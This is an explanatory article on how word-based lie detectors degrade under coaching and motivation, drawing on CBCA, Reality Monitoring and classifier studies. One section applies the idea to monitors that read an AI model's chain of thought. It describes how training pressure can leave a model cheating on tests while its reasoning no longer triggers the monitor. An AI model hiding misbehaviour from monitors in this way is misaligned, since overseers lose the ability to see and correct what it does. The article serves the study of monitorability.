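# How Word-Based Lie and Error Detectors Degrade When Speakers Know They Are Watched

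## How word-based detectors work and how their decline is measured

Word-based lie detection is the attempt to judge from a text alone whether its author is telling the truth. The text may be the transcript of a police interview, an online review, a company's annual report or the reasoning an AI model writes before it answers. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues date the first research to the late 1970s (*Verbal Lie Detection*, 2022). Criminal courts in several Western European countries now accept one such method as evidence.

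All these detectors rely on cues. A cue is a measurable feature of a text, such as the number of details in it, that differs on average between true and false statements. Because speakers choose their own words, a cue that works on people who have never thought about it may stop working on people who have. People who use a detector need to know how fast that happens.

People who judge statements without a method detect lies barely better than chance. When half the statements are lies, the average judge gets 54% right, according to a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo cited in *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection* (Loconte, 2026).

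### Three kinds of detector

Suppose a woman says in an interview that a stranger robbed her. An assessor trained in Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) checks the transcript for 19 features that the method's designers expected to be more common in accounts of real experience. These include when and where the event happened, complications such as a friend waiting at the wrong door, and unprompted corrections. In Reality Monitoring, the assessor counts sensory, spatial and temporal details, and counts the speaker's inferences against her. With either method, a high total is treated as evidence that the account is true. But the total also depends on factors unrelated to honesty. Vrij and colleagues point out that older children score higher than younger ones, and that a good interviewer raises everyone's score.

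A program can do cruder work much faster. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) uses a dictionary to assign words to categories such as self-reference or negative emotion, then computes each category's share of the text. In "I was worried and I left", two of the six words are self-references and one expresses negative emotion. The program would still count "worried" as negative emotion in "I was never worried". Researchers then test whether liars and truth-tellers differ in a category, and often they find no difference. In the meta-analysis that Vrij and colleagues summarise, self-references, negative emotion words and lexical diversity (the share of distinct words in a text) were each tested at least 22 times, and none was linked to lying.

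A classifier learns its cues from examples instead of using a fixed list. Its makers collect statements they know to be true or false, convert each text into numbers, and run a training procedure to find the combination of numbers that best separates the lies from the truths. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built from Hippocorpus, a collection of stories in which some writers recounted a memorable event and others invented a story to fit a summary of someone else's. The team trained the classifier on 4,542 stories and tested it on another 505, of which it labelled 78% correctly. The cues it learned can't simply be read off as a list, so a teacher who could explain the CBCA criteria to a liar can explain little about this classifier's rules. But a liar who is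 allowed to test statements on the classifier and see the results doesn't need its rules explained.

*Detecting Deception through Linguistic Cues*, which also appears in Loconte's thesis, compared how accurately people and models classified the same 62 interview transcripts, 32 genuine and 30 deceptive. Untrained judges got 54.7% right, and judges trained in Reality Monitoring got 59.4%. Models using features from two psychological theories reached 69.4%, and models using automatically extracted linguistic features reached 77.3%. Models using only the Reality Monitoring criteria did not significantly outperform the human judges. Each transcript accounts for 1.6 percentage points, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact gaps.

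### Why a lie might read differently from a truth

Word-based detectors rely partly on the difference between remembering an event and imagining it. Someone who was present saw and heard things in a certain place and order, and their account carries traces of that. Someone who was absent has to imagine those details and tends to fill the gaps with reasoning, such as "it was a cold night, so I must have worn a coat." Reality Monitoring is based on this difference.

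Liars also give less detail as a strategy. They want to seem honest and do not assume that people will believe them. Many keep the story simple because an investigator could check any extra detail, or they could later contradict it themselves. Vrij and colleagues describe two experiments that isolate this motive. In one, truth-tellers and liars went on the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about why they had gone. The interviewer never asked about that, so the liars could have told the truth about everything they did, but they still reported fewer details. In the other experiment, the liars left out one element of the mission and told the rest truthfully. Even the truthful part was less detailed than the honest group's account of the same events.

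How long a cue based on detail stays useful depends a good deal on why liars give few details. An instruction to add more should work at once if they are only holding back, but would do little if they cannot invent them. The mission experiments establish that holding back accounts for some of the gap, but not how much. Lacking a memory of the event is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because liars often put one false element in a largely true story or retell something that happened on another day, which gives them real sensory details to report.

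### Effect size, AUC and accuracy

Researchers measure the strength of a cue by its effect size, d, which is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Suppose truthful interviews contain 30 details on average and false ones 25, and the standard deviation within each group is 10. Then d = (30 − 25)/10 = 0.5. The groups overlap heavily. If the counts in each group follow a normal curve, about three in ten liars give more details than the average truth-teller.

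The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. When the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, d fixes the AUC:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If we draw one lie and one truth at random and subtract the truth's suspicion score from the lie's, the difference averages d standard deviations. Its own standard deviation is √2, because the variances of independent draws add. The lie ranks as more suspicious when the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d/√2). For d = 0.5 this is Φ(0.354), or about 0.64, so the detector ranks the pair correctly about 64 times in 100. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen's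 d*, gives conversion tables for 500 values and stresses that they assume equal variances.

Accuracy is the share of statements that a detector labels correctly. Calculating it requires a cutoff, the score above which the detector calls a statement a lie. With equal numbers of lies and truths and a cutoff midway between the two means, accuracy is Φ(d/2), so the same d = 0.5 gives 60%.

Accuracy is the most familiar of these numbers and the easiest to misread. If 10 of 1,000 travellers at an airport lie, a detector that is right about 80% of the liars and 80% of the honest travellers will catch 8 liars and accuse 198 honest people. A detector that passed everyone would be 99% accurate despite catching no liars. For this kind of reason, *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* recommends that researchers report accuracy separately for lies and truths, along with the proportion of each.

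Accuracy can also fall sharply while the AUC stays the same. If liars and honest people all start writing in ways that earn less suspicious scores, but their ranking doesn't change, the old cutoff will miss most lies. The detector's operator could fix this by lowering the cutoff. If the AUC falls to 0.5, however, moving the cutoff won't help, because liars no longer tend to score higher than honest people.

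### The normal strength of automated detection

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of work on automated detectors and pooled the results of 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets. Mean accuracy, adjusted to equal numbers of lies and truths, was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). For single LIWC-style cues, they cite an earlier meta-analysis with an effect size of 0.26, which corresponds to an accuracy of 55.2%. The table puts these results on one scale. Where a source gives only one of the three numbers, the others are calculated with the formulas above, so they are only as accurate as the assumption of normal curves.

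| Detector | d | AUC | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dictionary cue | 0.26 | 0.57 | 55% | Loconte and colleagues |
| CBCA or Reality Monitoring total, adults | 0.55 | 0.65 | 61% | Vrij and colleagues |
| Average automated model | 1.31 | 0.82 | 74% | Loconte and colleagues |
| Hippocorpus classifier | 1.53 | 0.86 | 78% | Pfründer and colleagues |

The team measured both the AUC and the accuracy of the Hippocorpus classifier, and the formulas convert one into the other almost exactly, which gives some reassurance that the normal curves are a fair approximation.

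The CBCA row fits less well. Loconte and colleagues put the accuracy of manual scoring at about 70%, so close to the automated figure that they describe a ceiling at 70–75%. An effect size of 0.55 corresponds to only 61%. Some of the difference probably comes from how psychologists have tested these methods. Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, found that most studies choose the best weights for the criteria on one set of statements and then report accuracy on those same statements. In their simulations, a tool with 19 uninformative indicators and 40 speakers could appear up to 84% accurate. At the sample sizes usual in the field, the practice overstated accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. Cross-validation is an easy remedy. Researchers fit the weights on, say, nine tenths of the statements, test them on the remaining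 tenth, and repeat until every tenth has served as the test. When Kleinberg and colleagues applied a version of this to real data from Scientific Content Analysis, a method popular with police forces, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 51.3%.

Automated studies rarely make that mistake, but they have other weaknesses. Fewer than a quarter of the models in the review by Loconte and colleagues were tested on an independent dataset, and those that were lost up to 4.7 points on average. One language model that Loconte describes reached 79% on familiar kinds of statement but fell to chance on a new dataset. The most reused data in the field pair genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fakes written by paid crowd workers, so a classifier may partly be detecting where a review came from. Bigger models have not helped much either. Transformer models, most of them trained further on labelled lies,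 beat simple statistical models by 3.5 points, while large language models, which researchers mostly prompted for a verdict, did 1.2 points worse. The review's literature search ended in March 2025, so it leaves out the strongest current models.

So a detector can lose ten points or more of accuracy even when nobody has tried to beat it. A study of decline therefore needs its own baseline from speakers who had no warning, using the same detector and the same kind of statement. Comparing a coached group's result with the accuracy published in another study proves very little. This applies to the 74.4% figure too, because Loconte and colleagues checked whether accuracy varied with the source of the data, the quality of the labels, the type of model and the test procedure, but not with what the speakers knew.

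### Four degrees of being watched

"Watched" can mean quite different things:

1. The speaker has something at stake, such as money or a criminal charge.
2. The speaker knows that someone will analyse the words.
3. The speaker knows the cues. A coached speaker is someone whom a teacher has told which cues a detector uses, and has sometimes helped to produce them.
4. The speaker receives the detector's score and can revise the statement.

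High stakes give liars a reason to try harder but don't show them what to change. A frightened liar may work hard at the wrong thing, since people asked to name the signs of lying often name poor ones. Liars who know their words will be analysed turn their attention from their face and hands to the text, but they still have to guess what the analyst is looking for. If they know the cues, they no longer have to guess and can use a targeted countermeasure, which is a deliberate change to a statement meant to make a lie pass as true. If they can see the detector's score, they don't even need to know the cues, because they can find out which changes work by trial and error.

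Speakers don't always acquire the items on the list in order. In the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, participants rewrote a statement up to ten times and after each version saw the classifier's label and its confidence. They saw the score but were not told the cues, and they had almost nothing at stake because the study paid them by the hour. A suspect in a police station is in the reverse position, with a lot at stake and no score to consult. Coaching can also change how honest speakers talk. If they too learn that detail makes them credible, they may add some, and the gap between them and liars can survive coaching that would have closed it if only the liars had received it.

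### Monitors that read an AI model's reasoning

Many AI models now reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, recommended that developers read this text for signs of an intent to misbehave, and warned that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

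Suppose a model must repair a program until it passes its tests, and a monitor checks the model's reasoning for signs of cheating. A keyword monitor is a program that flags the reasoning when it contains listed words or phrases, such as "skip the test". A sentiment monitor scores the emotional or evaluative tone of the text, often by counting listed words, as LIWC does. A language-model monitor is a second AI model that reads the first one's reasoning or actions and judges whether it is misbehaving, so it can recognise a plan to cheat even if the plan contains no listed words. Monitorability is how well a monitor can determine what a model is doing from the evidence available to it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports tests in which monitors that could read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was typically easier to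 monitor.

A lie detector for people looks for faint statistical traces in words addressed to a listener. A model's chain of thought may state its plan outright, because nothing in the task requires the model to persuade anyone at that stage. A monitor can therefore start with much stronger evidence than an assessor reading a transcript, so its performance can also decline further.

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could take that position away. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure assigns each one a number, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The resulting push on behaviour is called reinforcement learning pressure. If a monitor's flag lowers the score, flagged reasoning becomes rarer. The model may then be misbehaving less, or it may be misbehaving as before with reasoning that no longer triggers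 the flag. We can distinguish the two only by separately checking what the model did.

A coached liar changes words on purpose, knowing that someone will examine them. Training makes wordings that lose reward less likely, even if the model has no information about a monitor and no aim of hiding anything. A model can also respond to instructions that mention a monitor, which is closer to the human case. Experiments have to keep these two routes separate, because a model that shows no sign of awareness may still have been through thousands of rounds of selection.

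### Measures of speed

How fast a detector appears to decline depends on how time is measured. Coaching experiments count minutes of instruction, which measure how long the teacher spoke rather than how much the liar learned. These experiments usually compare a coached group with an uncoached one, so they show a single drop in performance but not how performance changes as coaching continues.

When speakers see a score, it is natural to count their attempts. Pfründer and colleagues counted how many rewrites it took to reach the largest change in the classifier's confidence, up to a limit of ten. Any such limit misses people who would have succeeded with more attempts.

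Studies of companies measure the decline over the years after researchers publish a list of words they treat as bad news, since anyone drafting an annual report can then consult it. But companies are not randomly assigned to read the list, and other things change over the same years that could account for some of the decline.

For AI models, the unit is the training step, which is one adjustment of the model's parameters, typically made after a batch of scored attempts. One step can therefore cover hundreds of attempts, and steps from training runs that are set up differently are not comparable.

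Minutes of coaching can't be converted into training steps, but the share of a detector's margin over chance that is lost can be compared across both. Chance is an AUC of 0.5, so a detector whose AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.66 has lost half its margin, however long the fall took. The loss counts as evasion only if the lie is still there. A speaker who removes the false claim from a statement has not evaded the detector, and neither has a model that has stopped cheating.

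## Liars with more at stake but no knowledge of the cues

Someone facing a criminal charge has a strong reason to choose words carefully but may not know which words matter. Psychologists disagree about how that pressure affects a lie. In 1997 Frank and Ekman argued for the leakage hypothesis, which holds that high stakes make lies easier to detect because frightened or guilty liars leak emotion through the face and voice. DePaulo and Kirkendol had proposed the motivational impairment hypothesis in 1989. They expected highly motivated liars to try to control all their behaviour, and to succeed with their words while their nonverbal behaviour became less natural. If they are right, high stakes make lies harder to detect from a transcript, even though they become easier to detect on video.

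A 1983 experiment by DePaulo, Lanier and Davis fits that prediction. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, reports that judges who could see the speakers caught highly motivated liars more easily than other liars. Judges who read transcripts caught them less easily, and motivation made no difference for judges who only heard the speakers. But the experiment measured the judges' opinions, and untrained readers may overlook cues that a trained assessor would count. It is therefore good evidence that motivated liars used more convincing words, but weaker evidence that the measurable cues had weakened.

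### Single cues

In *Cues to Deception* (2003), DePaulo and colleagues meta-analyzed 1,338 estimates of 158 cues. Most of the cues had no link to lying, and the remaining links were generally weak. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, lists the cues tested in at least ten studies, and the number of details ties for the largest effect. Truthful accounts contained more details, with d = 0.30 across 24 studies, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.58. Liars also made slightly more negative statements and complaints (d = 0.21, nine studies) and admitted less often that they had forgotten something (d = 0.42, but only five studies). The length of the answer, tested 49 times, made almost no difference.

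Cues were more pronounced when speakers had a motive to succeed. The effect was stronger when the motive concerned their identity, for instance when an experimenter presented skilful lying as a sign of competence, than when it was money. Some of this probably supports the leakage hypothesis. Voice pitch had a d of 0.59 among motivated speakers and about zero among the rest, and motivated liars also seemed more nervous. DePaulo and Kirkendol would also expect both changes. But a transcript preserves neither pitch nor a nervous manner, so these findings leave open what happened to the words.

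### Combinations of cues

Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, tested whether lies become easier or harder to detect as conditions approach those of a real investigation. They gathered 144 samples of speakers, totaling 26,866 messages, for which researchers had predicted lying from two or more cues at once. For each sample they took the multiple correlation R, which measures how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks whether a statement is a lie. R averaged 0.52, on a scale from 0 (the cues are no help) to 1 (perfect prediction).

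In 86 samples the speakers had no motive beyond the experimenter's instruction, and in 41 they had a moderate motive. The 16 samples with highly motivated speakers came from real life. Most of the liars in those samples were covering up a crime, and a few had made false allegations of sexual abuse. The table shows the AUC and accuracy calculated from each group's R, using d = 2R/√(1 − R²) and assuming equal numbers of lies and truths.

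| Motivation | Samples | R | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 74% |
| Moderate | 41 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 71% |
| High | 16 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 74% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Accuracy also did not differ significantly by whether the speakers were students, whether strong emotion accompanied the lie, or whether the speaker gave a monologue or answered an interviewer. These accuracies were not cross-validated, and Hartwig and Bond estimated that the same equations would correctly classify 68% of new statements.

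Hartwig and Bond favour an explanation called context overshadowing for why stakes make so little difference. Innocent suspects are also desperate for the police to believe them, so the pressure changes how both liars and truth-tellers behave and leaves the gap between them about the same. The 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo is consistent with this explanation. Motivated speakers seemed more deceptive to judges whether or not they were lying, particularly when the judges could see them. If word scores shift in the same way, a detector that keeps its old cutoff will misclassify more honest people as liars.

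This stability is weaker evidence for detectors that use only words. On average, about 62% of the cues in these studies were verbal. The rest were visible behaviour, features of the voice and general impressions. If high stakes weakened the verbal cues and strengthened the others, as the motivational impairment hypothesis predicts, R could stay the same. Hartwig and Bond found that the mix of cue types had no significant effect on R, but they tested the effect of motivation on all the cues together.

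### Why a combination can stay stable while its cues move

R can also hide changes in the verbal cues. Each research team fits new weights to its own speakers, so a high R means that some combination of cues worked in that sample, but the same combination may fail in others.

Suppose a detector uses two cues, the number of details and the number of negations, and the two are uncorrelated among liars and among truth-tellers. The best weighted sum then has an effect size of

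d = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Let details start at d₁ = 0.8 and negations at d₂ = 0.2. Together they give d = 0.82, or an AUC of 0.72. Now raise the stakes, and let the cues swap strengths, because liars supply more details but also deny more. A team that fits new weights to these motivated speakers gets 0.82 again. A detector that keeps its old weights of 0.8 for details and 0.2 for negations gets only

d = (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.82 = 0.39

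and an AUC of 0.61. It has lost half its margin over chance, and a meta-analysis of R would register no change at all.

These numbers are invented, but what they illustrate could happen. Porter and ten Brinke suggested in 2010 that high-stakes lies might come with different cues, and Hartwig and Bond leave that question to future research. Their own results suggest that the useful cue does vary. The strongest single cue in each sample had an average correlation with lying of 0.43, so one cue typically accounted for most of the predictive power. That correlation corresponds to d = 0.95, and Levine points out that no specific cue comes close to this when researchers average it over many studies. Either different cues were strong in different samples, or the strength was partly due to chance. Both explanations are a problem for anyone who buys a detector with preset weights, because the cues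 it relies on may be weak among the people they test.

### Cues that a computer counts

Hauch's meta-analysis is more relevant here because all its cues are verbal. It covers 79 cues from 44 studies in which a program, usually LIWC, counted the cues. Truth-tellers used more varied content words (d = 0.48), more words in total (0.24) and more words such as "but" and "except" (0.24). Liars used more anger words (0.27) and more negations (0.15). Some predictions failed. For example, tentative words such as "perhaps" were slightly more common in true accounts, although Hauch had expected liars to sound less certain.

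Hauch then sorted the studies by motivation. Some researchers had given speakers no incentive, some had offered a reward or told them to be convincing, and some had used statements from criminal cases. If the motivational impairment hypothesis extends to word counts, motivated liars should control their words better, and the differences in length, certainty, emotion and detail should shrink. Hauch also compared settings, which ranged from following written instructions, through typed chat and interviews, to two-way conversation, and expected most of the differences to grow as the exchange became more intense.

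Most of the cues' effects varied with conditions of this kind, and Hauch names motivation and the intensity of the interaction among those that mattered. This doesn't establish that motivation weakens the cues, since an effect that varies may also grow or reverse. A police interview is especially hard to interpret because it combines high motivation, which Hauch expected to narrow the gap between liars and truth-tellers, with a live exchange and an unpleasant subject, which Hauch expected to widen it.

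The cues are also so small that a detector would lose little accuracy even if one with d = 0.24 disappeared completely, and a partial loss is very hard to see. If motivation halved the effect to 0.12, an experiment with separate groups of motivated and unmotivated liars and truth-tellers would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Hauch's studies had about 3,800 speakers in total.

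### Weak incentives and uncertain truth

Experimenters can't threaten volunteers with prison, so the motivation they assign at random is usually a modest reward or an instruction to do well. A null result may therefore mean only that the speakers didn't care enough. This concern is reasonable, but Levine objects that theorists use it in a circular argument. They treat the absence of an expected cue as evidence that the stakes were too low, then use the low stakes to explain why the cue was absent. An independent measure of how much the speakers cared would avoid this problem.

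Speakers in real cases have more at stake, but researchers often can't be sure who lied. Random labelling errors make cues look weaker. If one statement in ten in each group has the wrong label, a true d of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.4. Labelling errors that depend on a statement's wording can make cues look stronger. In a German rape trial that ended in acquittal in 2011, two psychologists concluded that the complainant's statement was probably not based on real experience, partly because, according to press reports, the account of the alleged attack was less detailed than the complainant's usual way of telling a story. Nobody ever established what had happened. A researcher who treated such verdicts as the truth might find that "false" statements contain fewer details partly because a lack of detail had helped produce the verdicts.

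Hauch therefore included real cases only when several independent kinds of evidence supported the label, and still advised caution because a statement's wording might have influenced the outcome of the case. Even with perfect labels, comparing real cases with laboratory studies would not isolate the effect of motivation, because suspects also differ from student volunteers in what they are lying about, how long they have had to prepare and who is questioning them.

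### Cue effects that shrink

Findings about cues have also replicated poorly. In the data of DePaulo and colleagues, cues that researchers had studied more often had smaller average effects, which Levine calls a decline effect. The effect size for voice pitch fell from d = 2.26 in a 1981 meta-analysis to 0.21 in the 2003 one. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to argue that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power may have inflated many effects so much that researchers can't tell whether any given one is real.

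This matters most for claims about motivation, because splitting the studies by motivation leaves fewer estimates in each group. The figure of 0.59 for pitch among motivated speakers comes from only part of the evidence behind the overall 0.21. The increase that DePaulo and colleagues found may therefore be partly real and partly a result of small sets of estimates tending to exaggerate effects.

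A cue that is linked to lying in one study can even be linked to honesty in another. In a 2005 experiment, Levine and colleagues trained people to watch for four nonverbal cues that earlier research had linked to lying, and the trainees did worse than people with no training. When the team coded the recordings, three of the four cues ran opposite to what the earlier research had found. The recordings had only two speakers, who differed from each other far more than their lies differed from their truths. Verbal cues also vary in direction. In Hauch's collection, the effect for total words ranged from 1.43 in one direction to 1.25 in the other.

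Levine attributes strong results in single studies to overfitting, which Kleinberg and colleagues also found in tests of verbal methods. If a study has 64 speakers and ten cues unrelated to lying, the fitted R will still be about 0.4. The average numbers of speakers and cues in Hartwig and Bond's collection are close to these, although a few studies with huge numbers of cues pull the cue average up. But overfitting is unlikely to be the full explanation. It should produce a higher R in studies with more cues and a lower R in studies with more speakers, and Hartwig and Bond found no significant sign of either. Unpublished studies also gave much the same R as published ones, which counts against publication bias as the main explanation for the combined result.

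For liars who have a strong motive but don't know the cues, the best estimate of the loss in detection accuracy is close to zero. This estimate is loose, because a change of several percentage points could easily go undetected in sixteen highly motivated samples, and nobody has cleanly separated verbal cues from other cues. Anyone using a word-based detector on such people should refit and test it on motivated speakers, including honest ones, because the cues that worked on volunteers may no longer work, even if others have replaced them.

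## Short coaching against Criteria-Based Content Analysis

Motivated liars who don't know the cues have to guess which words to change. Coaching can teach them the cues in a few minutes, and psychologists have tested its effect mainly on Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA). CBCA is an obvious target because courts accept it as evidence and anyone preparing a false story can look up its published criteria.

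### What the two methods count

CBCA rests on the Undeutsch hypothesis, stated by the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch in 1967, which holds that a statement drawn from memory of a real experience differs in content and quality from one based on invention or fantasy. In 1989 Steller and Köhnken compiled the 19 criteria that assessors use to look for that difference. The method began as a way to assess children's testimony, and researchers later extended it to adults.

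Köhnken gave two reasons why truthful accounts should meet more of the criteria. Some features are hard to invent, such as an odd detail or a remark quoted word for word. Others are easy to produce, such as self-corrections, admissions of forgetting and doubts about one's own account, but liars avoid them for fear of looking dishonest. A liar who learns that such remarks sound honest can add them.

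The term Reality Monitoring comes from memory research, where Johnson and Raye used it in 1981 for how people work out whether they experienced an event or only imagined it. Vrij (2008) gives a personal example in *Detecting Lies and Deceit*. When asked who had been in the car on a certain drive, Vrij named three people, but one of them, the driver's girlfriend, had not been there. On reflection, Vrij could picture the driver and the front passenger, including the passenger's gestures, but had only inferred that the girlfriend was in the back, since she must have got home somehow.

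An assessor looks for the same traces in a transcript. "She said to sit down" contains a sound detail, and "the pieces fell on to the floor" contains a spatial one. "Because she was quite clever, she won the game" contains an inference, which counts against the speaker. Detail, reported speech and information about time and place count in the speaker's favour under both methods. But CBCA has no criterion that points towards lying, so a low total means only that the assessor found little evidence of truth.

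Few liars would work out the CBCA criteria on their own. Vrij reviewed four surveys of what people believe about the criteria. People correctly expect true accounts to contain more details and more descriptions of how those involved reacted to one another. But they often expect unusual or superfluous details, and references to time and place, to be more common in lies. CBCA research suggests they are more common in true accounts. Liars who act on these beliefs will therefore leave out some details that would have made them seem truthful, and a list of the criteria corrects this mistake.

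### Informed liars and a CBCA expert

Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000), in *Effect of Informing Liars About Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, randomly assigned 45 people to three groups. One group watched a video of an event and described it truthfully. The other two had to describe the event as though they had seen the video, and one of these groups was first told about CBCA.

The informed liars scored about as high as the truth-tellers and significantly higher than the uninformed liars. The team could not separate informed liars from truth-tellers by their total scores. According to Vrij, a British CBCA expert who also judged the statements caught 69% of the uninformed liars but only 27% of the informed ones.

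An assessor who believes most high-scoring speakers will also believe most liars who score as high as honest people. The expert's 27% catch rate, though lower than a coin toss would give, therefore doesn't show that the expert found informed liars more believable than honest people. The AUC was probably close to 0.5.

The researchers then told the expert that some of the liars had been coached, and asked for a second judgement. This time the expert caught 40% of the informed liars, roughly two more people in a group of about 15. The warning gave the expert a reason to be more suspicious, but no way to tell which of the good statements came from coached speakers. Judging more strictly also risks classifying honest people as liars.

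The experiment gave the information only to liars, which put CBCA at a disadvantage. Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues (2002), in *Will the truth come out?*, therefore taught some CBCA criteria to truth-tellers as well as liars. The participants ranged from five-year-olds to undergraduates and were interviewed about a staged event in which someone wiped a blackboard. Truth-tellers scored higher than liars only when the liars had not learned about CBCA.

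### The 2004 blackboard experiment

The most informative of these studies, *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story* (Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, 2004), tested 180 people: children aged 6–8, 11–12 and 14–15, and undergraduates. In the main version, truth-tellers played the board game Connect 4 with an experimenter while a visitor came in, remarked on being hopeless at the game, wiped some mathematical formulas off the blackboard and left. The liars played no game and saw no visitor. The experimenter admitted wiping the board and asked them to pretend that a visitor had done it during a game. Some of the older participants were instead accused of wiping the board themselves, which made no significant difference.

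The experimenter promised every participant a small reward if the interviewer believed them: £5 for undergraduates, £2 for older children and a present for the youngest.

Half of the participants received light coaching. The experimenter told them that the interviewer would be more likely to believe a story with lots of detail. The other half received heavy coaching, which added specific advice. For everyone except the youngest children, it covered eight points:

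- what the visitor looked like and wore
- how the people in the room reacted to one another
- what they said
- something unexpected, such as dropping some of the game pieces
- the speaker's own feelings
- the visitor's feelings
- admitting to having forgotten small things
- correcting any mistakes

Participants practised their story with the experimenter, who checked it for the first six points and asked about any that were missing. Truth-tellers received much the same advice but had to describe what had really happened.

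According to the paper, the training lasted less than ten minutes. It still gave liars more help than reading a list of the criteria would, because it included a rehearsal with someone who knew them.

Two coders who didn't know which statements were true then scored the transcripts on 15 of the 19 criteria. For most criteria, a statement earned one point if the feature appeared at all. One self-correction therefore counted as much as five, and a coached liar needed only one example of each of these features.

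Under light coaching, truth-tellers averaged 6.50 points and liars 5.80, with a standard deviation of 1.4 in each group. The effect size is

d = (6.50 − 5.80)/1.4 = 0.5

which corresponds to an AUC of 0.64 by the formula given earlier. For the heavily coached groups, the team reported F = 0.82, where F is the statistic that tests whether two means differ. With N people split about evenly between two groups, d is approximately 2√(F/N), so

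d = 2√(0.82/89) = 0.19

and the AUC is 0.55. The table gives the results for both methods. The heavily coached CBCA means are worked back from the paper's overall averages, so they are approximate.

| Method and coaching | Truth-tellers | Liars | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBCA, light | 6.50 | 5.80 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| CBCA, heavy | about 6.95 | about 6.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Reality Monitoring, light | 3.95 | 2.65 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
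| Reality Monitoring, heavy | 3.60 | 2.95 | 0.7 | 0.69 |

At face value, heavy coaching removed about three fifths of CBCA's margin over chance. Liars' scores rose by about 0.8 points and truth-tellers' by about 0.45, so CBCA still distinguished the groups slightly only because truth-tellers improved too. The heavily coached liars scored slightly higher than the lightly coached truth-tellers. If only the liars had received the eight pieces of advice, CBCA would have been no better than guessing, as in the 2000 experiment.

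A gain of 0.8 points is small on a 15-point scale, particularly after a rehearsal that covered so many of the criteria, but it was enough to close the original gap of only 0.7 points. CBCA did poorly even among the lightly coached, where total scores correctly classified about 69% of the liars but only 50% of the truth-tellers, or 60% overall.

### A loss on a method nobody had taught

Reality Monitoring also lost accuracy, although the participants heard nothing about it. Its d fell from about 1.4 under light coaching to 0.7 under heavy coaching, a loss of a little over two fifths of its margin over chance.

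Liars' Reality Monitoring scores rose by 0.30 on a five-point scale, and part of the explanation must be that the method overlaps with Criteria-Based Content Analysis. A liar who follows the advice to describe the visitor's clothes adds visual details, and one who makes up a conversation adds sound details. People who learn to beat one detector can therefore weaken another that relies on related cues, even if they don't know it exists.

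But the truth-tellers' scores fell by 0.35, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing. This is odd, because they had been advised to say more about an event they remembered. The coaching may have encouraged guesswork. Someone who tries to say how the visitor was feeling will probably make an inference, and any inference took a point off the score. The paper gives this idea little support, because Vrij and colleagues found no significant effect of coaching when they analysed the number of inferences separately. The truth-tellers may instead have worked through the points on the list and neglected where and when things happened, but the published scores aren't enough to establish the reason.

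The gap between honest speakers' and liars' scores can shrink because honest people change how they talk. An operator who tracked only the liars' scores would miss this change.

Reality Monitoring still separated the groups after heavy coaching, with an AUC of 0.69, which was higher than CBCA's under light coaching. It had separated them much better than CBCA to begin with, and it used a cue that none of the eight coaching points covered, the number of inferences. Undergraduate liars made 1.55 inferences on average, against 0.24 for undergraduate truth-tellers. When the team added the number of inferences to the two total scores, they classified 84% of the lightly coached speakers correctly, although they had fitted that combination to the same speakers.

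Reality Monitoring may be vulnerable to coaching. A teacher who knew the method could tell liars to describe what they saw and leave out their reasoning. In 2008 Vrij knew of no published study that had tried this, but he suspected it would work.

### How much the 2004 experiment establishes

The evidence that coaching raised CBCA scores is fairly strong. Heavily coached speakers averaged 6.79 and lightly coached ones 6.12, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. There is weaker evidence that coaching also made CBCA worse at telling liars from truth-tellers.

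The gap between truth-tellers and liars was significant under light coaching but not under heavy coaching. This doesn't prove that the gap shrank, because two gaps can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold without differing much from each other. The proper test of whether the gap changed between conditions is the interaction, which was not significant for CBCA (F = 0.82, by coincidence the same value as before).

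The experiment was too small to establish whether coaching weakens CBCA. The fall in d was about 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.9, so coaching may have eliminated CBCA's advantage or left it intact. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size would need about 1,400 people.

The interaction was significant for Reality Monitoring (F = 5.02), and the interval for the fall in d runs from about 0.1 to 1.3. The clearest sign that coaching weakened detection therefore appeared in a method that the coaching had not covered. This result still needs some caution, because the team first tested both scores together and found no significant interaction.

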